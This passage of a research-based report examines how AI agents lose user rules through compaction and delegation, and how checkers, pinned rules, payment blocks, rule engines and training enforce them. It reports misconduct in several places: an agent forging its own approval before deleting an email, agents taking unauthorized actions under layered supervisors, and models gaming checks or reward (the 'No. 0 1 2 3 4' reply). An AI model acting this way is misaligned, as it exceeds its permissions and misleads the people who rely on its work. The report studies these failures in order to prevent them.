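The paper's main figure, that only 17% of inserted constraints survive, is a simple average over eight methods and three kinds of history. Two of the methods don't write summaries, and one of those keeps only the last five turns, so it could hardly preserve a rule from the first message. Excluding these two raises the average to 23%. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The 17% therefore applies to this mix of methods, and a given product could do much better or worse.

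The chat histories were the hardest. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first could look like part of a long-finished conversation, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software changes, along with the long records of agents carrying out those requests. No compaction method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints, yet compliance after compaction was 80% to 86% with every method, including one that retained only 0.8%. When the constraint was restated, compliance was 93% to 98%. In most cases, the model would apparently have chosen the compliant response anyway.

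### Length, position, repetition and emphasis

Summaries of shorter histories dropped fewer constraints. Retention reached about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries were about the same length however long the history was, so a longer history left less room for each constraint.

Position mattered too. These are the figures for gpt-oss-120b on tool-use histories, using the prompt with a constraints section:

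| Position of the constraint | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Constraints survived more often when they were close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end, but people tend to state them at the start.

Compacting earlier may not help much over a whole session. If a constraint has a 59% chance of surviving each compaction at 50,000 tokens, it has a 35% chance of surviving two, about the same as its chance of surviving one compaction at 100,000 tokens. This assumes the second compaction is as risky as the first, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

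Repeating the constraint raised retention quickly up to about 10 mentions, and the gains ended at around 30. Emphasis also helped. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b retained 24.4% of constraints with no added wording, 38.3% with "This is an important constraint:" in front, 36.3% with "For the rest of this session", and 37.1% with both. Stronger wording did little for direct compliance in earlier experiments, but it helps here because summarizing leaves some content out, and a label such as "important" marks the constraint as content to keep.

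### A separate list of constraints

When the general prompt also asked the summarizer to keep every constraint, retention on the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attached to the summary after compaction. Retention rose to 90.3–95.1% across the three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93.4–96.3%. The method did worst with constraints on actions, the kind Yue had given, and missed about one in eight.

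The list has weaknesses that matter for exact rules. The small model restates each constraint again, as one sentence, and the judge accepts paraphrases. None of the 15 constraints contains a spending limit or an exception, so the results don't show whether "up to $200, except on gift cards" would be preserved exactly. The procedure also only adds constraints, so if the user later withdraws one, something else has to remove it.

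### Frontier agents on long tasks

Compaction looks much less harmful in a second study, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (at maximum reasoning effort) and GPT-5.4 (at medium) stayed about the same across these settings, although GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction happened early. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, so it could have missed small effects.

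Summaries in the same runs left out some of the rules. The instructions for rebuilding a program forbade copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Salle and colleagues counted how many of these three rules each summary omitted.

| Model | Average missing, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
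| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The prompt for these summaries included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, since each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. Part of that increase is probably because Opus, which lost the fewest rules, compacted less often than the two GPT models and so contributed fewer of the later summaries.

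They also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users stated. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

### Why both results can hold

An agent that is rebuilding a program can lose most of the conversation and still continue, because its files show what it has finished and the original program shows what remains. A ban on using the internet isn't recorded in the files, so the agent can't recover it once a summary omits it. Yue's instruction likewise existed only in the conversation. The benchmark score measures only progress on the program, so it can stay steady even when such rules are lost.

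This doesn't explain why 81% of constraints survived in the coding sessions and 17% in ConPact. Over a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described features to build, and ConPact has almost none of those. But even instructions to leave something alone survived 63% of the time, so the content of the constraints can't fully explain the gap. The coding sessions also used different models and software, and the count included only constraints that still applied to the current task.

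### From a lost rule to a broken one

The program-rebuilding runs don't show that losing a rule causes violations, because cheating began before the first compaction. Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Governance Decay*, using seven models and rules such as making no purchase above $100. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule, the rate was 47%, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

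The violations came from the missing rule, and not just from the length of the conversation. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in a long conversation without compaction, 60% when Chen removed the rule from its summary, and none when Chen put it back. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of rules when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

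Violations rose most for rules specific to one organization, such as a refund limit. They rose by 50 points for these rules, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database. Models often follow general safety rules without being told. Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, and increasing the word limit from 15 to 300 raised the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%.

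### Passing a rule to another agent

When one agent delegates work to another, it writes new instructions, which also have to preserve the user's rule. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks, such as preparing a batch of payments without issuing them. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
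|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Agents working as equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to supervisors restating the task for the workers below them. They found that more than seven in ten losses of the constraint happened at the first handoff. The results for individual models suggest that lost constraints are only part of the problem. With three levels of supervisors, the figures were:

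| Model | Constraint weakened or lost | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 67.5% | 39.5% |

Qwen3.7 Plus acted without authorization in a third of the tasks, even though its constraint was almost never lost. The model judge that looked for losses missed about a sixth of those found by human labelers, far too few to explain the unauthorized actions. Most of Qwen's workers apparently received the rule and broke it anyway.

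GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. It often lost the constraint when it delegated, but as a worker it was cautious enough to do little harm. When Sol instructed cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, unauthorized actions rose to 39.5%, compared with 15.3% when Nano also led. Companies that use a strong model to direct cheap ones should test the combination, because the increase would not have been apparent from either model's own results.

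The same study tested attaching a formal policy to each handoff and letting agents tighten the policy but not loosen it. This prevented unauthorized actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, because agents tightened the policy without knowing what later steps would need. Checking each action against the user's original request wrongly blocked far fewer calls.

Sun and colleagues' study of handoff notes about missing approvals also shows which part of a constraint matters most to the next agent. In one comparison, agents working from the damaged notes took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only the name of the missing approval lowered the rate to 73.4%, while adding only an explicit label that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. Unlike "do not send," "security approval is missing" can be read as background information.

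Loss of the constraint also depended on how the note assigned responsibility. When the note handed the unresolved approval to the next agent, 60.8% of agents took the forbidden action. After repeated summarizing, 31.9% did, even though summarizing damaged more of the notes.

Information can also get lost when a worker agent reports back to its supervisor. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a worker couldn't open a web page because the site blocked automated visitors. It didn't report this, so its supervisor kept sending the same request. If a worker is refused an approval and doesn't report it, the supervisor could likewise keep repeating the request, or assume that the approval was granted.

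### Shortened and simplified rules

People also ask models to rewrite policies in plain language, but there is little evidence on how often details are lost. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which deals with simplified legal text, lists omission as a type of error and gives the example of an insurance clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. It doesn't report how often such omissions occur.

It also accepts replacing "automobile" with "vehicle", as long as the simplified text uses the new word throughout. That change is reasonable when explaining a policy to a customer, but in an instruction it could extend the rule to motorcycles. The people who rated the sentences were reluctant to call any two of them equivalent, which seems wise. A plain-language version is safer as an explanation beside the official rule than as a replacement for it.

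### What to pin, repeat and recheck

Pinning means copying a rule unchanged into the new context after every compaction. In Chen's experiment, this brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens. The shop should pin the exact sentence it tested, including its number and exception, rather than a model's rewording. The system prompt is a good place for the rule if the software doesn't compact it. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but raised them by 50 points when it was in a user's message.

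A pending decision needs pinning along with the rule. For a $50 gift-card refund that is waiting for approval, the note to the next agent could be:

*Do not pay this refund yet. It is on a gift card and needs the manager's approval, which we have requested but not received. Until then, tell the customer that the request is under review. The rule is: "Get approval for any refund above $200 and for every refund on a gift card."*

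It helps if the writer of the note can consult the full record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied knowledge passed between agents and found that notes written with access to the record recovered most of what handoffs had lost.

One reminder after compaction may not be enough. Chen's agents faced the forbidden request soon after compaction, but the inbox sessions ran much longer, and 13% of those still ended in deletions. Software can repeat the rule at intervals, especially just before a step that could break it. The software should also replace the pinned text when the rule changes, or the agent will receive both versions.

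After each handoff, a text search can confirm that the pinned sentence is still there word for word. Someone should also read a sample of the notes, starting with those from the first handoff, and check for descriptions of the task that contradict the rule. To test behavior, the shop can give a copy of the agent three unapproved refund requests: $200 on shoes, $250 on shoes and $50 on a gift card. The agent should pay only the first. The conversation before the test has to be long enough to trigger at least one compaction, which apparently never happened with Yue's small inbox.

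## Enforcing a constraint outside the prompt

A model can break a rule even when it receives the rule word for word. If no wording is reliable enough, the shop can check each output and try again, hand the decision to a program, or train a model to follow such rules better. Almost all of these remedies need a test of whether an output complies, and that test limits their reliability.

### Several attempts, one that passes

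The simplest remedy is rejection sampling. The software generates several answers, runs a checker on each and keeps one that passes. If each attempt passes with probability p and attempts are independent:

chance that at least one of n attempts passes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If half of all answers pass, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%, and with seven attempts it is more than 99%. If only one answer in ten passes, the chance with four attempts is about 34%.

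Attempts that share a misreading are not independent. If the model takes "on gift cards" to mean refunds paid onto gift cards, it will probably make the same mistake every time it sees a gift-card purchase. When half the orders always pass and half always fail, the average pass rate is 50%, but only half the orders succeed no matter how many attempts are made. In a milder case, half the orders pass 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The average is again 50%, but four attempts succeed on 67% of orders, compared with 94% if every order had an independent 50% chance on each attempt.

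The average pass rate therefore can't show how much extra attempts will help. It is better to run each of several dozen orders a few times and count the ones that never pass. In the spacecraft test, for example, the scenarios that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed failed again on every retry. Clearer wording or a different model is more likely to fix such failures than another attempt.

Dong and colleagues found that rejection sampling worked better on IFEval++ than the other methods they tried. With three answers per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B handled all ten versions of a request more often than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their study. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers. Extra attempts help so much because the score requires success on every version. A model that passes each version 90% of the time would pass all ten only 35% of the time with one attempt at each, but 99%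 of the time with three independent attempts.

The comparison favours the small model because Llama got only one attempt. The same program chose the small model's answers and scored them, so it never chose wrongly. A shop that wants polite notices has no such program to choose the polite ones.

### Review and revision

A model can revise its draft instead of starting again, but it first has to find the error. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), summarising earlier work, identifies this step as the main bottleneck in self-correction. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models overestimated their own compliance with constraints on code. Telling a model to check its answer before sending it is therefore a poor substitute for a separate checker.

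In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models did not have to detect their own errors, because a program told them after every draft exactly what still needed fixing, such as how many words to delete. The study gave nineteen models up to eight revisions per task, on three kinds of task with 480 tasks each. The first kind required an exact word count and certain phrases, the second required words in set positions, and the third required a set number of sentences and also banned certain words or limited sentence length. The table shows how often some of the models eventually met every requirement.

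| Model | Exact length | Word positions | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

With a checker and a few revisions, the two strongest models almost always meet exact counts in short texts. Their success rates include first drafts that already passed, so they don't measure the benefit of feedback alone. But models also differ in how well they revise. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised Qwen's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged after feedback, whether it was told to delete ten words or add twenty.

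Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft character for character, and once a run had done this, it was much less likely to recover. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped the repetition but didn't reliably improve the final result. Software can easily detect a repeated draft and pass the task to another model or a person instead of using up the remaining attempts.

When no program can check a constraint, how the model reviews its answer matters. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, had Llama 3.3 70B review its own answers with a separate prompt for each type of constraint. Code counted characters for length limits, and the model judged the rest. The model then changed only the faulty parts, because rewriting the whole answer often broke constraints it had already met. A judge model preferred the revised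 answer 65.8% of the time, but only 48.1% of the time when one prompt reviewed all the constraints together, which was no better than leaving the answer alone. The answers stopped improving after about three rounds.

Those percentages cover only the 11,686 of 30,000 revisions that Llama itself had scored as improvements. Park also trained the model on the revised answers, which raised its IFEval score from 61.7% to 64.3%, while training on answers from a plain self-review left it at 61.4%. Dong and colleagues measured 92.1% for the same model without any such training, so something in Park's setup, perhaps a limit of 500 tokens per answer, seems to have lowered the scores. The gain from training may not appear in a setup where the model scores higher to begin with.

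### Code that counts, filters or blocks

A program can apply many rules itself instead of checking whether the model applied them. It can calculate how much of the daily refund budget remains, or hold back any notice that contains "guarantee". For a format such as JSON, software can use constrained decoding, which at each step excludes any token that would break the format. This ensures the right structure as long as the answer isn't cut off, but the values can still be wrong.

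Blocking is the strongest option for actions. The shop can have its payment system reject any refund above $200 or on a gift card unless there is a record of a manager's approval. The model must not be able to edit that record, since an agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own approval before deleting an email.

A block also needs complete data and has to cover every route to the action. A check on card payments won't stop the agent from issuing store credit through a different tool. If the shop means the limit to apply to the total refunded on an order, a check on single payments won't stop two refunds of $150.

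Strict code can also do harm. Cutting every notice at 100 words enforces the limit but may remove the refund amount. In the office-task experiment on handoffs, an automatic policy stopped the unauthorised actions but also blocked many calls that the tasks required. The shop should test its refund block with permitted refunds as well as forbidden ones.

### Turning an instruction into checks

Writing a checker for every instruction takes time, so Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, had a model write the checks. Their tool, NSVIF, combines a language model with formal logic. Consider this instruction:

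*Write a polite notice of at most 80 words that mentions the order number or the customer's name.*

The model first lists the constraints and expresses how they relate:

valid = polite and (at most 80 words) and (order number or name)

It then writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can test, such as the word limit, and a prompt for each one that needs judgement, such as politeness. Each prompt asks about only one constraint. If a program crashes, the model gets three chances to repair it. If all three fail, a model judges that constraint too. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results.

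To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, a set of 820 instructions paired with outputs, of which 391 comply and 429 don't. Each instruction has two to ten constraints. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF had an F1 score of 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary GPT-4.1 judge. A judge that approved every output would score 64.6%, so the numbers of errors are more informative than the F1 scores.

| Method, all with GPT-4.1 | Violations approved, of 429 | Good outputs rejected, of 391 |
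|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 347 (81%) | 2 (1%) |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Several judges who debate | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
| NSVIF without code for single constraints | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| NSVIF | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The ordinary judge missed four out of five violations, partly because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate word counts instead of counting. Better prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and only the full method kept both low.

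NSVIF approved 23 violations, all because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the checker and the changed version passed. Using ordinary software to pass the text along should prevent this. NSVIF also rejected 18 good outputs, 12 because GPT-4.1 misjudged the tone or topic and one for failing a constraint that GPT-4.1 had invented.

With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF's F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary judge, and Su and colleagues conclude that NSVIF did worse. It misclassified constraints in 508 instructions, for example by searching for the word "education" to check whether the topic was education. Its precision and recall imply that it rejected three-quarters of the good outputs but approved only about 28 violations, against about 360 for the judge. NSVIF is still the better choice if an approved violation would do serious harm and another attempt is easy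 to make.

VIFBench suits this method well. Code can check eight of its ten constraint types, and Su and colleagues chose the other two, tone and topic, because they are relatively objective. A policy that depends mostly on judgement would benefit less.

The error rates also affect rejection sampling. If half of a model's answers comply, about 5% of those that NSVIF approves will be violations. If only one in ten complies, the share rises to about a third, because more of the answers being checked are violations. Rejection sampling therefore needs a more accurate checker when the model rarely complies.

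Specific feedback also helped with repairs. GPT-4.1 retried nine instructions it had failed, and it satisfied all nine within five rounds when NSVIF identified the violation. When told only that it had failed, it still had not satisfied three of them after 15 rounds. Nine cases is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to make naming the violation a sensible default.

### Letting a solver apply the rules

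NSVIF checks an answer that a model has already written. Simpson and colleagues instead take the decision away from the model. In their rule engine, a model reads the policy once and writes its rules in a restricted programming language. A solver then applies those rules to each case. For a chain in which A is required unless B applies, C cancels that exception and D overrides everything, the test is:

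passes = A or (B and not C) or D

The solver always accounts for every exception in this formula, gives the same answer every time, and takes less than a millisecond per case.

The engine got all 225 scenarios in the researchers' own benchmark right, including the spacecraft and insurance cases that models had failed. This result was close to guaranteed, because the benchmark measures accuracy against the same formal rules that the engine runs. The test also didn't cover having a language model write those rules, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

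A second test is more informative. It used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal questions. The researchers' software generated rules from each task's published description, with test cases and, in some tasks, guidance from the researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case, and the solver applied the rules to them. The table compares this combination with models that answered directly.

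| Tasks | Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen by the researchers (99 cases) | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Six chosen at random (850 cases) | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| All nine | 94.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 62.7% |

Simpson and colleagues chose the first three tasks because their rules combine several conditions, which suits the engine. They also adjusted their guidance for those tasks while looking at the full test data, so the engine's large advantage on them is probably inflated. On the six random tasks, its lead over both Claude models is small enough to be due to chance.

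Most of the engine's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the prompt. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt contained worked examples. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on the tested half of that task from 53.9% to 92.9%, compared with the engine's 97.4%.

The researchers' employer, Aethis, sells the engine and is using it in a British immigration pilot where solicitors review its assessments. The LegalBench results modestly support the idea that a solver helps when a rule combines several conditions. For a rule with one condition, the answer depends almost entirely on whether the model extracts the right fact.

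### Translation into code is also a restatement

Encoding a policy restates it, so all the losses described for other restatements can happen here too. Suppose the model turns the shop's refund rule into this:

approval_required = amount >= 200 or on_gift_card

If the encoded rule requires approval for refunds of exactly $200 but the policy doesn't, the solver will wrongly require approval for every such refund. Running the same case repeatedly won't reveal the error. Testing against answers calculated from the same code won't either, because a perfect score shows only that the solver applies the encoded rules correctly.

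Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the engine executes its rules correctly, not that the rules include the whole policy or encode it faithfully. As a safeguard, experts write test cases, including edge cases, that the encoded rules must pass before use. For the 20 harder insurance scenarios, the researchers wrote down the expected answer and the reason for it before consulting the engine. The shop can likewise have someone decide a list of refunds from the written policy without seeing the code.

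Translation can also lose a rule without a visible failure. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used models to convert guidelines with exceptions into a logic program, then discarded any lines that didn't compile. If the discarded line were the shop's gift-card exception, the remaining program would run normally and allow every refund up to $200. The method also gives the model a separate outline of the rules, which might still contain the exception. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method improved results by up to 13.2% on conditional statements but only 5.5% on exceptions. Software that decides real cases should stop and report any line that fails to compile.

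An advantage of encoding a rule rather than restating it in a prompt is that once someone has checked the code, it stays the same when the model changes, and correcting an error fixes every later decision. The facts given to the solver still need checking, because if a gift card is labeled "not a gift card", the solver will allow the refund.

### Training on checkable constraints

A company that controls its own model can train it to follow constraints by using a checker to reward answers that pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tested this on five setups of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It also tested CALIF, which changes the reward to protect answer quality.

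CALIF asks how probable an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints. A string of required keywords would be very improbable, while endless repetition would be suspiciously probable. Before training, the original model writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and the probabilities of these two answers set a range. If v is the share of constraints that a new answer satisfies, the reward is:

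- v if the answer is less probable than the range
- v + 0.1 if it is within the range and satisfies at least one constraint
- 0 if it is more probable than the range

| Average result | Before training | Checker reward only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench prompts with every constraint satisfied | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Answer quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Scores above the original model on three broader benchmarks | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

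IFBench uses constraint types that weren't in the training data, so some of the skill carried over to new checkable constraints. It carried over poorly to requirements that need judgement. With the checker reward alone, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning fell from 18.1% to 12.4% on AdvancedIF, where experts wrote the criteria. CALIF improved IFBench scores less than half as much as the checker reward alone, but its gains usually extended to the broader benchmarks.

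Large models can also satisfy a constraint in a way that makes the answer worse. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question and told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. That reply scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the requirement.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on new variants of IFEval prompts, and the share of requests it handled in all ten versions rose above 45%. Training on general instructions slightly lowered that share. Because the training prompts came from the same source as the test, the result shows that a model can become more consistent on familiar constraints, but not that it will handle new kinds.

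Constraints without a checker are harder to enforce. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) improved models with 2 and 3 billion parameters but notes that its method doesn't naturally extend to style or vague requirements. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains a separate scorer for such constraints. It labels an answer written with the constraint in the prompt as a success and an answer written without it as a failure. This provides training data without human labeling, but some of the labels will be wrong because models don't always follow a constraint in their prompt.

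### Matching constraints to remedies

The shop would rarely need to train a model for one refund rule. The table lists a suitable remedy for each kind of constraint, assuming the shop has already tested the wording.

| Constraint | Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit or forbidden word | checker, then another attempt or a revision that names the violation | exact definitions of what to count or search for | the model repeats the same failure |
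| Data format such as JSON | constrained decoding, or code that assembles the parts | a full description of the format | correct structure with wrong values |
| Spending cap or required approval | code that blocks the action | reliable records and control of every route | split payments or missing data |
| Chain of exceptions | rule engine | accurate facts and independently written test cases | an encoding that changes the policy |
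| Tone or topic | a separate judge for each requirement, with people reviewing a sample | labelled examples, including borderline ones | errors by the judge |
| Several kinds in one text | code for what can be counted and judges for the rest | a capable model or person to separate them | a missing or invented constraint |
| Many checkable constraints across many tasks | training, with a separate reward for quality | access to the model and varied constraints | poor answers that pass the checks |
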